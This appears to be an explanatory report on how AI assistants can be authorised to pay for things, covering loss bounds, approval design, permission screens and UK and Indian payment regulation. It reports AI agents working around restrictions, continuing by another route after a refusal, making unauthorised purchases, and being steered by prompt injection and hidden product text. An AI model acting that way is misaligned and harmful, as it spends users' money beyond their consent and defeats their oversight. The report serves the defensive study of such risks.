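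Having a person review suspicious payments is worth the cost only if the payments are large enough. The median payment in Srivastava and Paul's data was $0.007, so a review at an assumed $1 would cost 143 times as much as the payment. They estimate that the whole system costs less than the payments it protects once the median payment reaches about five cents. The shop's owners could sensibly review a $30 subscription, but for two-cent charges they would do better to review the assistant's spending as a whole.

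### How much a batch of valid payments can lose

A batch of payments can also go wrong when the payer has approved every payment in it. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, each of four payouts had an approved alternative recipient, and an attacker misdirected money by choosing the wrong recipients. Their method, ActWithin, limits how many payouts may go to alternatives. They prove that, under certain assumptions, no rule can reduce the worst-case loss further without blocking legitimate plans.

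The payer must list every exact payment in advance, including the alternatives, and set the maximum number of switches, q. The attacker controls the agent and can submit the listed payments in any order, but can't forge signatures or alter the count of switches. Each listed payment can go through only once. The most restrictive assumption is that the payments fall due before the payment system can find out which approved plan is the right one.

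Since the right plan makes at most q switches, at most q of the original payments can be wrong. The limit also lets at most q alternatives through, so at most q of those can be wrong. If each alternative is for the same amount as the original, this gives

**Largest wrong total = the sum of the 2q largest payments**

If q switches are permitted and the batch has fewer than 2q payments, the largest wrong total is the sum of the whole batch. With payouts of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units and one permitted switch, the largest wrong total is 12 + 4 = 16 units.

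No rule can do better. Suppose the right plan switches the 12-unit payout, but the attacker submits another complete plan that the payer has approved, which switches one of the 4-unit payouts. The system must accept it because it has no way to distinguish this plan from the one the payer wants today. The original 12-unit payment and the switched 4-unit payment both go to the wrong people.

Zheng and colleagues tested ActWithin on a local installation of MetaMask's wallet software, using eight payments with amounts taken from simulated bank data. At most two of the payments could switch to an alternative recipient, so there were 37 possible plans. All 37 went through under both ActWithin and a cap on the total amount sent to alternative recipients. In the worst attack, 75% of the money went to the wrong recipients under the cap, compared with 65% under ActWithin.

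Even the best possible rule left almost two-thirds of the money at risk. Holding payments until the payer confirms the right plan can help much more, because only the payments that can't wait are exposed. If they can all wait, the possible loss falls to zero. In calculations for the same eight payments, ActWithin had no advantage over the amount cap when four or fewer had to go out early. A firm whose supplier payments can wait a day should therefore consider holding them before it sets up a complicated limit.

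The study doesn't estimate how often attackers take over agents, and its bound doesn't measure whether the approved payments were good ideas. If the owners put an unreliable supplier on the list, ActWithin will count a payment to that supplier as correct.

### Purchases that work like transfers

Payment limits check who receives the money, but the payee isn't always the person who benefits. An assistant could buy a gift card and transfer its value by sending someone the code, possibly in an ordinary email that no bank sees. Similarly, it could top up a prepaid account that belongs to someone else.

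A dishonest seller can make a transfer look even more like a purchase. Suppose a thief sets up a fake software company, and the shop's assistant pays it $50 for a subscription. The payment has a merchant name, a plausible category code and an acceptable amount, but the assistant has in effect sent the thief $50.

The nearest experimental evidence comes from a test of what Srivastava and Paul call service laundering, a kind of fraud in which each payment follows the rules and only the overall pattern is suspicious. Their software did no better than chance, flagging 6% of these sessions and 6.5% of honest ones. The test had only 35 service laundering sessions and didn't specifically involve gift cards, so it can't show how often a gift card purchase would escape notice.

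An allowlist of named sellers would block most of these purchases, if none of them sells gift cards or prepaid balances. For sellers that do, the owners could have the codes sent to an email account the assistant can't read. The assistant could still waste money on a gift card, but it would have trouble giving the value to someone else.

### Sellers that exploit the assistant

A seller can cheat an assistant just by asking for too much money, without hiding its identity or breaking into anything. In Chen and colleagues' tests, simulated sellers sometimes asked for more than their listed price or asked models to pay again for data they had already bought. Models accepted the inflated price in 60 of 343 cases (17%) and paid again in 52 of 108 (48%). They failed 175 of the 960 payment runs, and paying twice and paying above the listed price were each the main cause of 55 failures.

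Results varied widely between models, even from the same company. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay again, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted all nine. Sonnet also completed all 27 tasks that mainly tested buying what it needed within a budget, but only 7 of the 26 that mainly tested its resistance to dishonest sellers. An assistant's record of staying within budget is therefore weak evidence that it can resist dishonest sellers.

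In one task, both models had spent $0.012 of a $0.024 budget when a seller asked them to pay again for a data sheet. Opus refused and bought the sheet from another seller for $0.010. Sonnet paid the original seller another $0.001 and failed the task for paying twice, though it spent $0.009 less in total than Opus. Paying the extra $0.001 was arguably sensible, but paying twice would be a worse habit with a $300 advertising bill.

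More reliable models don't have to cost more. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 78 of the 80 payment tasks without a payment or budget error, at an average cost of $0.26 per task, compared with $0.44 for Sonnet. These figures come from one attempt at each task, and the purchases were very small. BlockRun, the company behind the benchmark, also runs the service the models used.

Chen and colleagues recommend checking receipts for repeat purchases and comparing each quote with the listed price. Price checks work well for a fixed $30 subscription, but less well when prices legitimately vary. In Srivastava and Paul's simulated traffic, 14.6% of honest purchases cost at least 15% more than the original quote. Their software therefore had to tolerate large differences, and it caught only 3% of sessions with an overcharging seller. The shop's owners could require an exact price for software but would need a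 looser limit for servers billed by usage.

Sellers can also influence an assistant without overcharging it. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) asked AI models to choose between closely matched headphones or coffee machines. They added a sales message to one product, then raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. The audit included 113,472 trials.

| Message added to the headphones | Extra price it offset with GPT-4o | With Claude Sonnet |
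|---|---|---|
| A best-seller "chosen by over 10,000 customers" | 12.9% | 1.8% |
| The top best-seller, chosen by over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 0% |

If the first message worked equally well for software, GPT-4o would be about as likely to choose a $34 photo-editing tool as an otherwise identical $30 one. Both models are old, and newer ones may respond differently. Buecheler and colleagues also warn that a model that is less sensitive to price will appear easier to influence. Still, both tools fit the shop's budget, so the owners might never notice the extra $4.

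Sellers can use AI to find such weaknesses. Allouah and colleagues had an AI agent rewrite product descriptions to appeal to AI buyers. In a quarter of their experiments, a single rewrite significantly increased the product's share of purchases. The order in which offers arrive can also matter. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites an earlier study, Magentic Marketplace, in which buying agents favoured the first proposal so strongly that replying quickly gave sellers 10 to 30 times the advantage that offering better quality did.

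The other side can also take advantage of an assistant in negotiation. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that employees talked an AI shopkeeper into selling products at a substantial loss. The later employee market is better evidence about buying because Anthropic randomly gave some participants a weaker model. Buyers represented by the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, paid $2.45 less on average for the same item than those represented by Claude Haiku 4.5. That is roughly 12% of the average price, which was about $20.

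The people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice, and rated the fairness of their deals almost exactly the same as the others did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to what it paid. So the shop's owners can't assume they got a good price because they feel satisfied or because they firmly instructed the agent to get one.

### Planted text and valid approvals

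An attacker can use prompt injection to turn any permitted payment against the principal, and is much more likely to succeed with repeated attempts. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models on 1,024 tasks. The original planted text succeeded in 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the model. When attackers could revise the text and try up to 64 times, they succeeded in 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and at least 79% against each of the others.

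Attacks that had to change something in an application, as a payment would, succeeded less often, at 8% against Sonnet 5 and 29% against GPT-5.5. Neither model is among the newest, but a low success rate for fixed attacks would be little reassurance about any model that an attacker can test repeatedly.

An assistant may also overstep even when no one is attacking it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. These findings are a good reason not to rely on a model's restraint.

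A check outside the model helps stop forbidden payments. Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, replayed thousands of human-written attacks in a simulated bank and found 140 payments to forbidden recipients in 76,842 runs without such a check, but none in 69,297 runs with one. However, the check would have had no basis for blocking a payment for the wrong thing if the recipient was approved.

A signed mandate has the same weakness if the deception happens before anyone signs it. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes attacks on a shopping agent built with Google's payment protocol, in which text hidden in a product description changes how the agent ranks products. The resulting mandate can have a valid signature and still not match what the user wanted. If the shop's owners see only the tool the assistant recommends, they might approve it without knowing a better one was available.

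## How do users set the limits, and when must the assistant ask?

The shop's owners can also require approval for a payment, rather than allowing or forbidding it outright. For example, they can let the assistant choose a photo-editing tool and fill in the order, but make it wait for one of them to approve the $30 charge. Mandato's *confirm* class works this way, and the same arrangement applies when an assistant drafts a bill and a person releases it.

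*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, places this arrangement near the top of a five-step scale of autonomy. Each step is named after the human's role. The examples in the last column apply the scale to the shop.

| The human's role | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps with a defined task on demand | Explains a seller's price list |
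| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the human | Narrows down the choice of tools with the owners |
| Consultant | Compares options and recommends one | Recommends the $30 plan |
| Approver | Prepares or starts an action, and the human authorises key steps | Fills in the order and waits |
| Observer | Acts continuously within agreed limits while the human monitors | Buys and renews software within the $200 cap |

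When owners move from approver to observer, they stop approving each purchase and grant the assistant standing authority instead. They can do this for one payment type and not for another.

### What people would delegate

Mills reports that one in five UK adults are open to AI making decisions for them, especially about debt, pensions and investments. The review's survey reportedly covered 5,026 bank customers in April 2026. Of these, 36% would use assistive AI, 30% would use AI that acts with permission, and 20% would use fully autonomous AI. Reportedly, 20% of people reviewing their investments already used AI, compared with 7% of those dealing with bills and subscriptions.

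People therefore seem most interested in using AI for investments, which the shop's owners withhold, and less interested in using it for subscriptions, which the owners allow. But using AI for advice is different from letting it pay. Someone can ask an assistant to compare two pension funds and then move the money herself. She may want advice because the choice is difficult, which is also a good reason not to let the assistant make it alone.

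The same gap appears in shopping. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten, as in Mastercard's figures, would let an assistant complete the purchase.

### Approving each purchase with Link

Stripe's Link wallet requires the user to approve every purchase. It is for personal use unless Stripe agrees otherwise, so suppose one of the shop's owners wants the photo-editing tool for her family pictures. Her assistant picks the $30 plan, goes to the checkout and sends her a "spend request" through Link.

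According to Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, a request for a card payment must include the amount, the seller's name and web address, and an explanation of at least 100 characters. A list of the items is optional. The owner has 30 minutes to approve the request with a passkey, fingerprint or face scan. By default, however, Stripe's software stops checking for an answer after ten minutes, so the assistant may miss a later approval.

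The assistant writes the explanation, so the owner depends on it to describe the purchase correctly. Link tells users that they are approving only the proposed amount, and that they remain responsible if the assistant buys a different product. The owner's approval limits what she can lose on the purchase, but she still has to check that she got the right product.

If tax raises the price to $32.40, the assistant has to ask again for approval of the new total. Some checkouts show tax or shipping only after the buyer enters card details, so one purchase can require two approvals.

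### Standing budgets and disconnected assistants

When Link launched the wallet, Hill wrote that Stripe planned to let people set spending limits and choose when an assistant could act without further approval. According to Link's help page, users must still approve every purchase. The October 20 version of Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026) is looser because it makes users responsible for approving each request "to the extent required", which would allow standing budgets.

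The September 30 version of Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026) already provides for standing authority in a stablecoin wallet. A user may be able to set transaction limits, approved recipients, schedules and triggers, and software can then sign payments within those permissions while the user is away. The user can revoke a permission, but this doesn't undo payments already submitted.

Suppose the owner approves the photo-editing subscription in March and disconnects her assistant in June. According to Link, the assistant can no longer request cards, and its open requests and unused virtual cards expire. But Stripe warns in its October terms that disconnecting an assistant may not stop recurring payments the user has already approved. In the September terms, it tells users to cancel subscriptions with the seller.

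Whether the seller can still charge her probably depends on how the assistant paid. Link's virtual cards work only once, so a second monthly charge to one should fail. The wallet can also pay some sellers with a token, and Stripe's example of a token payment is a subscription. The owner should therefore cancel the subscription with the seller before disconnecting the assistant, while she can still ask it what it bought.

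### Why one approval doesn't raise the limit

A company can give standing authority for small payments and require approval for large ones. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fictional finance director who may approve supplier payments of up to $100,000 each but needs a second approver above $25,000.

Jane gives an AI agent a much narrower authority. The agent may pay approved cloud-services suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month, and can't pass this authority on. It may also prepare larger payments, or payments to new suppliers, for people to approve. Jane needs a second approver for amounts above $25,000, but that rule is separate from the agent's monthly limit.

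| Proposed payment | What happens |
|---|---|
| $3,800 to an approved supplier | The agent pays without asking |
| Two payments of $4,000 at the same moment, with $5,000 left for the month | One goes through, and the system refuses the other |
| $50,000 to a new supplier | Jane and a second approver must both agree |
| $6,000 to an approved supplier the next day | The agent must ask, because its limit is still $5,000 |

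The last row extends the original example. Jane used her own authority to approve the $50,000 payment, so the agent's authority didn't change. If the approval had raised the agent's limit to $50,000, the agent could have made later payments of that size without either approver seeing them first.

The two people approve one exact payment. As in AP2, a hash ties their approval to the payment details, which here include the destination account. If someone changes the account number after Jane approves, both people must approve again. Once both have approved, the system issues a credential that works once, for that payment only.

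In the second row, the system sets money aside before it pays, so simultaneous payments can't go uncounted in the running total, as they can with Stripe's cards.

Blackburn and colleagues work for ChainIT, which developed the system. Their scenario isn't a test of it. They acknowledge that the approvals don't help if a fraudster deceives Jane about what an invoice is for.

After many approvals, Jane's agent could ask whether it still needs to check with her, like the shopping agent that Visa's product chief imagined. But she would have to grant the new limit separately, because a run of approvals might not mean that she trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working.

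### Asking too often and asking too rarely

People who have to approve many requests tend to stop paying close attention to them, a problem that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) and many other works call approval fatigue. The problem is older than AI agents. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), earlier research found that few people read or understand the permissions they grant when installing an app, and that people accept familiar-looking consent notices by habit.

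*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that asks its reviewer five times a day can be safer than one that asks 500 times.

Some users stop reading approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval. Some did so because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in one session. The reports don't show how much riskier automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many users had it on and suffered no damage.

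*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of asking. The 113 participants, who all worked outside software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as adding $12 travel insurance or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

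One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI model decided which actions needed approval. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, including spending money.

| Result | Approve everything | AI model decides when to ask | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Share of the seven extra actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
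| Share of extra actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Approved the insurance when asked | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Approved the lounge pass when asked | 32% | 39% | 61% |

Requiring approval for every action blocked the most extra actions, even though it produced the most requests. Participants in this group still approved 40% of the extra actions. The result doesn't rule out approval fatigue, since 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone. The participants also had no real money at stake.

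It isn't clear why people with their own rules approved so many requests. Those who chose "never" for a category received no requests about it, so the people who did get requests may have been more permissive. This can't fully explain it, because the group also blocked fewer extra actions overall. Only the difference from approving everything, not the difference from the AI model's choices, remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

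Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so an owner's confidence in her settings is weak evidence that they protect her.

### When a request is worth the interruption

The earlier formula for expected loss can help decide when to ask. With no refund, asking is worthwhile if

**p × L × c > t**

As before, p is the chance of a wrong payment and L is the amount at risk. We add c, the share of wrong payments the owner refuses, and t, the cost of interrupting her. If each request takes a minute and her time is worth $30 an hour, t is 50 cents. Yan's participants needed only about eight seconds per action, but they had nothing else to do.

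| Chance of a wrong payment | Share of wrong payments refused | Ask above |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | $42 |
| 2% | 30%, because the owner is tired | $83 |
| 10%, because the seller is new | 60% | $8 |

The 60% comes from Yan's first group, and the other inputs are assumptions. Together, these inputs suggest that the assistant should ask about almost any purchase from a new seller, but not about small payments to a familiar one. Requests become less useful as users tire of them, so asking about trivial payments can also weaken the check on large ones.

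For a subscription, L is the total cost until someone is likely to review it. For the photo-editing tool, that is $360 for a year, so the owners should approve the subscription at sign-up.

Some companies have reached similar conclusions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants systems to refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. It also describes an Amazon product that lets the reviewer change an action's details instead of just approving or refusing it. With such a feature, the shop's owners could switch an annual plan to a monthly one without starting again.

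Another option is to ask only when a purchase looks doubtful. Shimizu and colleagues tested a second AI model that checked whether the product information answered the shopper's stated concern, such as whether a shoe was wide enough. If the information didn't answer it, the assistant had to ask. When the assistants had their most permissive instructions, the check led to 181 requests, compared with 657 under a rule of always asking, and stopped every purchase based on missing or conflicting information. The test used constructed cases that suited the check, and real product pages would probably be harder.

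The law firm Goodwin, in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), raises the possibility of treating a purchase as authorised if it meets the most important conditions, such as being refundable. Having the user review all the terms before each purchase would reduce risk more but make the product less attractive.

An assistant can also wait for a better time to ask. Ferreira's theoretical paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) treats waiting and deliberately doing nothing as choices alongside acting and asking. If a subscription renews in two weeks, the assistant could save its question for a monthly review.

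### Can people state their limits in advance?

When people write their own rules, they mostly put off the decision by having the assistant ask them. Yan's participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 about money.

The categories may have been too broad for firmer rules. Before setting the rules, participants judged two examples from each category. In 66 of the 140 cases, they gave different answers to the two examples, so neither "allow" nor "never" could have matched both. The shop's owners would have the same trouble with a single rule about "spending money", but they could decide much more easily on "renew this tool at up to $33 a month".

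People also disagree about which purchases an assistant should make without asking. Shimizu and colleagues had 15 people imagine themselves as shoppers and choose "don't buy", "confirm first" or "buy automatically" for a range of products and hotel bookings. Even in the most favourable version of each case, where the product suited the shopper, had a normal price and could be returned, 37 of 63 answers were "confirm first" or, less often, "don't buy". Two of the 15 had co-written the study, but leaving them out didn't change this pattern.

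Overall agreement among participants was only 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed most about whether a purchase could be undone and least about price and how well a product suited the shopper. A default such as "ask before buying anything non-refundable" might therefore suit more people than a default price limit.

Asking people about example purchases may reveal their limits better than asking them for rules. After learning from 30 to 40 of a person's answers, a simple statistical model correctly predicted about 79% of the time whether that person would allow an automatic purchase. But in a test with one person, a model trained on clothing purchases got only about a third of the answers right for hotels, and vice versa. An assistant that has learned the owners' habits with software should therefore not assume that it knows their limits for advertising.

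Stating a cap does help. The 16 AI models that Shimizu and colleagues tested almost never bought an otherwise suitable product priced 20% above the shopper's limit. Under the more permissive instructions, however, they bought 91% to 99% of the time whether the price was 12% or 90% of the limit. An assistant with a $200 cap may thus make a $180 purchase as readily as a $24 one, which is a good reason to also set a lower amount above which it must ask.

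More detailed instructions reduced unauthorized purchases but didn't eliminate them. Without a list of a person's preferences, the models made between 39% and 87% of the purchases that the person wouldn't have allowed automatically. With a list, they made between 11% and 48%. But they also failed to make 36% of the purchases that the person would have allowed, up from 15% without the list.

### A permission screen for the shop

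A good permission screen has to settle which types of payment the assistant may make, how much it may spend, whom it may pay, when its authority expires, what happens at renewal, when the owners get a notice, and what happens if they revoke the authority. The owners might fill it in like this:

| Setting | Subscriptions | Advertising | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly cap | $200 | $1,500 | $800 |
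| Pay without asking | Four named software sellers, up to $50 each time | The shop's Google and Meta advertising accounts, up to $300 each time | The shop's Google cloud account and one AI company, up to $100 each time |
| Ask first | New sellers, annual plans and free trials that become paid | New platforms | New suppliers and jobs likely to cost over $100 |
| Authority expires | After a year | On the campaign's last day | After three months |
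| Renewals | Automatic unless the price rises by more than 10% | None; each campaign needs new authority | Month by month only |
| Notices | Three days before each renewal | Daily total | At $400, and a weekly total |
| If revoked | Show each subscription, to keep or cancel | Stop the campaigns and remove saved cards | Stop running jobs and cancel access |

The assistant still has no authority over transfers, investments, borrowing, gifts or cash-like payments. As an exception, it may prepare the bank transfer to the shop's advertising agency, but one of the owners must send it. The card issuer won't see this payment, so the owners have to subtract it from the $1,500 themselves.

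The notices are timed so that the owners can still act. With a daily total, they might notice a mistaken $300-a-day campaign after one day instead of four, reducing the expected loss from $24 to $6. A runaway job spending $100 an hour would trigger the $400 notice after four hours.

The 10% renewal rule follows an example in Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question*. To apply it, the assistant should compare each price with the last one that the owners approved. If it compared each price only with the previous month's, a seller could raise a $30 fee by 9% every month, and the $50 payment limit wouldn't block a payment until the sixth increase.

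Sellers may keep charging after the assistant's authority ends, so the screen should list every active subscription with a link to cancel it, and confirm which ones the sellers have cancelled.

Owners also need to decide what a refusal covers. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent then continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. An owner who refuses a photo-editing tool should be able to specify whether she is refusing only that tool or all photo-editing tools.

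Before the owners save their settings, the screen could show them which payments the assistant would ask them to approve, as Yan recommends. Suppose that in a typical month the assistant renews three subscriptions, one at a price 20% higher, and wants to buy one new tool. It also makes 20 advertising payments and 600 two-cent payments for AI models, and prepares one transfer to the agency. The owners would get 625 requests if they had to approve every payment, but with these settings they would get three, for the price rise, the new tool and the transfer.

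## What do regulators permit for each type of payment?

Financial law mostly allows the shop's owners to let software spend, invest or give away their own money, even unwisely. The company that runs the assistant has less freedom, because regulators require licenses for many activities involving other people's money, such as sending it or managing investments. The type of payment can therefore determine whether the company may offer a feature at all.

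In Britain, as Mills explains, a company needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) if it carries out a specified activity with a specified product "by way of business", meaning continuously and for commercial purposes. The Treasury defines the boundary of what needs authorisation, which regulators call the perimeter. The FCA can regulate the activity whether the company is a bank, a technology firm "or even a dentist".

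### How the licence depends on the payment

Suppose the shop is in London and its assistant comes from a software company with no financial licence. The table shows how British law would probably classify some things the assistant might do. The definitions come mainly from the Payment Services Regulations 2017 and a 2001 order that lists regulated activities, and both predate assistants that can make payments.

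| What the assistant does | Activity it may involve | Does the provider need authorisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a £300 chair with the owners' card | Acting as a buying agent | Usually not |
| Buys the same chair by bank transfer | Payment initiation | Probably, if it instructs the owners' bank |
| Holds the owners' money and pays people from it | Payment accounts, money remittance or electronic money | Almost certainly |
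| Finds the owners a loan | Credit broking | Often, depending on the borrower and the loan |
| Recommends a particular share | Investment advice | Disputed for general-purpose AI |
| Chooses shares and buys them | Managing investments | Almost certainly |

Regulators treat purchases of goods most lightly. A provider whose software types the owner's card number into a checkout never holds the money, and the card companies that move it already have licences. The 2017 regulations also exclude payments made through a commercial agent who negotiates or concludes a purchase for either the buyer or the seller, but not both. A provider could lose that exclusion if sellers also paid it to close sales for them. Mills expects referral fees and paid placement to develop in AI services, and warns that they could make it less clear which activities are regulated before regulators adapt.

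If the assistant pays for the chair by instructing the owners' bank, its provider is probably offering payment initiation, an online service that starts payments from an account held elsewhere. That normally requires authorisation even if the provider never handles the money. Paying for the chair this way is still a purchase, so licensing requirements don't closely match the distinction between purchases and transfers.

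Riskier payments do not always require stricter licences. Under the European Union's 2015 payments directive, which the British regulations put into national law, a company that only remits money needs €20,000 in starting capital. One that only initiates payments needs €50,000 and insurance, and most other payment companies need €125,000. These requirements mainly help ensure that the company can meet its obligations, and do not reflect how likely a customer is to send money to the wrong person.

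British consumer credit law gives a two-person partnership much of the protection it gives individuals, so a provider that helped the owners apply for a £10,000 business loan might need authorisation as a credit broker. It probably wouldn't need authorisation if they had set up a company, or if they were borrowing more than £25,000 for the business.

Investment involves several activities, such as advising on the merits of a particular share and managing a portfolio with discretion over what to buy. If the owners choose a fund themselves and have the assistant pay £200 into it every month, the provider exercises no such discretion, though arranging the purchase may still need authorisation.

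The regulatory boundary is least settled for advice. According to Fatchett, in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, the FCA's published position is that people who use general-purpose AI models aren't receiving regulated financial advice. He thinks this conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny", since the FCA acknowledges that people use these models to make investment decisions. Mills writes that licensed firms report being unable to offer the kind of personal recommendation that an unlicensed chatbot gives freely. If Fatchett is right, a provider could need a licence well before its assistant moved any money.

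### The FCA's November 2026 guidance

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 24, 2026) sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Companies have to work out which existing licences their agents' activities require, because the document doesn't create a special licence for AI agents.

The main distinction is between giving information and acting. According to *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026), a company must examine its regulatory position once its agent starts transactions, moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions. Calling itself a technology provider doesn't exempt the company, because Parliament sets the boundary of regulation.

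*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists five activities that may require authorisation: payment services, financial promotions, authorised information services, credit broking and financial advice. The list doesn't include subscriptions, advertising or computing, but paying for any of them could still count as "payment services" if the assistant instructs a bank to pay.

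An agent may also come to need a licence after its launch. Suppose the shop's assistant begins by comparing interest rates on savings accounts. A software update then lets it move spare cash into whichever account the owners pick, and a later one lets it pick the account. The provider may have started a new regulated activity with the first update, though the owners might see only a more convenient product. The FCA plans to keep assessing agentic services as they change, and can intervene against companies that offer regulated services without authorisation.

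The FCA expects banks to work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help. It also asks them to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, or payments from a wallet that an agent controls. The owners' bank could therefore refuse a payment that the owners have permitted and the provider is licensed to initiate.

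A licensed firm remains responsible for an AI system it buys from someone else, and its senior managers are accountable for it. The firm must also follow the Consumer Duty, FCA rules that require firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA wants agents to have clear limits and has described good and poor practice for firms. None of these accounts mentions a type of payment that agents may never make, or an amount above which a person must approve the payment.

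Payments that need no financial licence still come under other laws. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, explains how existing rules apply to personal AI agents. The forum brings together four British regulators: the FCA and those for competition and consumer protection, personal data, and communications. If the shop's assistant chose a misleading software subscription, for example, the competition and consumer regulator would be more likely to help than the FCA.

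The four regulators followed this with a joint letter to ministers on November 16, setting out what they expect of companies that bring personal agents to market (DRCF, 2026). So far, the regulators have mostly explained existing law. The Payments Association's *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins* reports that the FCA and the Treasury are also considering whether payment rules need to change for agents.

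### Mandates with scope, limits and revocation

Mills thinks some change is needed because the people who wrote the payment rules assumed that a human would approve each payment. In his example, a traveller asks an agent to find a train from London to Cardiff that evening and book a standard fare. The agent can check the traveller's diary and choose a train, but someone has to be able to show that the agent had authority to buy the ticket.

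This is harder when the assistant buys something months after the owners set its limits. The bank would then have to decide whether the purchase falls "within a valid, live and properly scoped delegation of authority", as Mills puts it. Britain has no register of agent operators, so the bank may not be able to tell the owners' assistant from an impostor.

He recommends that the FCA consider minimum conditions for agents that act for consumers. These would include valid instructions, a link between the agent's identity and its user's, and verifiable mandates that state the agent's scope, its limits and how the user can revoke its authority. These conditions might apply to the shop's advertising budget as follows.

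| Part of the mandate | The shop's version | What the bank has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The owners and this particular assistant | Whether the request comes from that assistant |
| Scope | Bills from two named advertising platforms | Whether the payee is one of them |
| Limits | £300 per payment and £1,500 a month | The amount, and the total already spent |
| Revocation | Either owner can cancel at any time | Whether the mandate was still in force at that moment |

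A bank could check every item in the last column without guessing a payment's purpose. A regulator can require a mandate to be verifiable, but the owners still have to write it in terms that somebody can verify.

Revoking an assistant's authority needs the most cooperation between companies. Each platform currently handles revocation differently, so cancelling the authority with the assistant's provider may not cancel the permission recorded by a card company. A useful standard would require every company that relies on the mandate to check that it is still valid, or would make the mandate expire after a short time unless the owners renew it.

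Mills considers four ways to develop a common standard: a protocol for agents in British finance, standards within the FCA's open finance programme, an international agreement, or a protocol covering the whole economy. Open finance is a plan to let customers share data from savings, insurance and other products, as they can with bank accounts. He prefers the open finance option because its standards could reach many firms, but acknowledges that assistants may spread faster than the programme develops. The Model Context Protocol for AI tools is already spreading, but he finds it lacks strong identity guarantees, clear mandate structures and strong audit standards.

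The FCA hasn't adopted all of the review's recommendations. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reported that the FCA was adding six of them to existing work. The Bank of England has similar concerns. Deputy governor Sarah Breeden, quoted by Pinsent Masons, says one of the biggest issues is how users can securely authorise agents, "especially for multiple transactions".

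### Lines that regulators drew before AI

British regulators have required banks to support variable recurring payments. A customer authorises a licensed company to start a series of payments from her bank account, and she can withdraw her consent. Unlike a traditional direct debit, the arrangement caps each payment and the total for each period at amounts she has agreed to and the bank can enforce.

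In 2021 the Competition and Markets Authority required Britain's nine largest current account providers to offer these payments for "sweeping", moving money between a customer's own accounts. A company might move a customer's spare cash into savings or use it to pay off their overdraft.

The authority began with a kind of transfer, which fits poorly with a rule that allows purchases and withholds transfers. When both accounts belong to the same person, she still has the money after a mistaken payment, though she might incur an overdraft fee. A thief also gains little unless he controls the second account. In December 2023 the Payment Systems Regulator proposed extending the system first to payments to utilities, regulated financial firms and government, which it considered relatively low-risk, rather than to small purchases in general.

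For the shop, regulators have largely solved the easier problem of paying known payees. Variable recurring payments would let an assistant sweep the shop's spare cash for months under one consent. This suggests that Mills goes too far in writing that the consent used in open banking "cannot accommodate an agent acting over days or weeks". But that consent is for a known destination, so it wouldn't let the assistant choose a new software seller and pay it by bank transfer.

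India's rules for recurring payments vary by category. The Reserve Bank of India requires customers to authenticate when they set up a standing mandate on a card or similar payment method. They must receive notice at least 24 hours before most later charges, with a chance to opt out. They must also authenticate each payment above a certain amount.

That amount was ₹2,000 when the system began in 2019, and India's central bank raised it to ₹15,000 (around $160) in June 2022. In December 2023 it set a higher limit of ₹100,000 for mutual fund subscriptions, insurance premiums and credit card bills. Under a standing permission, a mutual fund payment can therefore be more than six times as large as a software subscription before it needs further authentication.

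These limits are almost the reverse of the shop's rules, but they cover a different task. An Indian investor who sets up a monthly payment has already chosen the fund, which is a regulated business, and she owns her shares in it. The software only has to pay the agreed amount on the agreed date. The shop's owners are worried about an assistant that chooses the investment. A sensible rule could let an assistant make the payment but not choose the investment.

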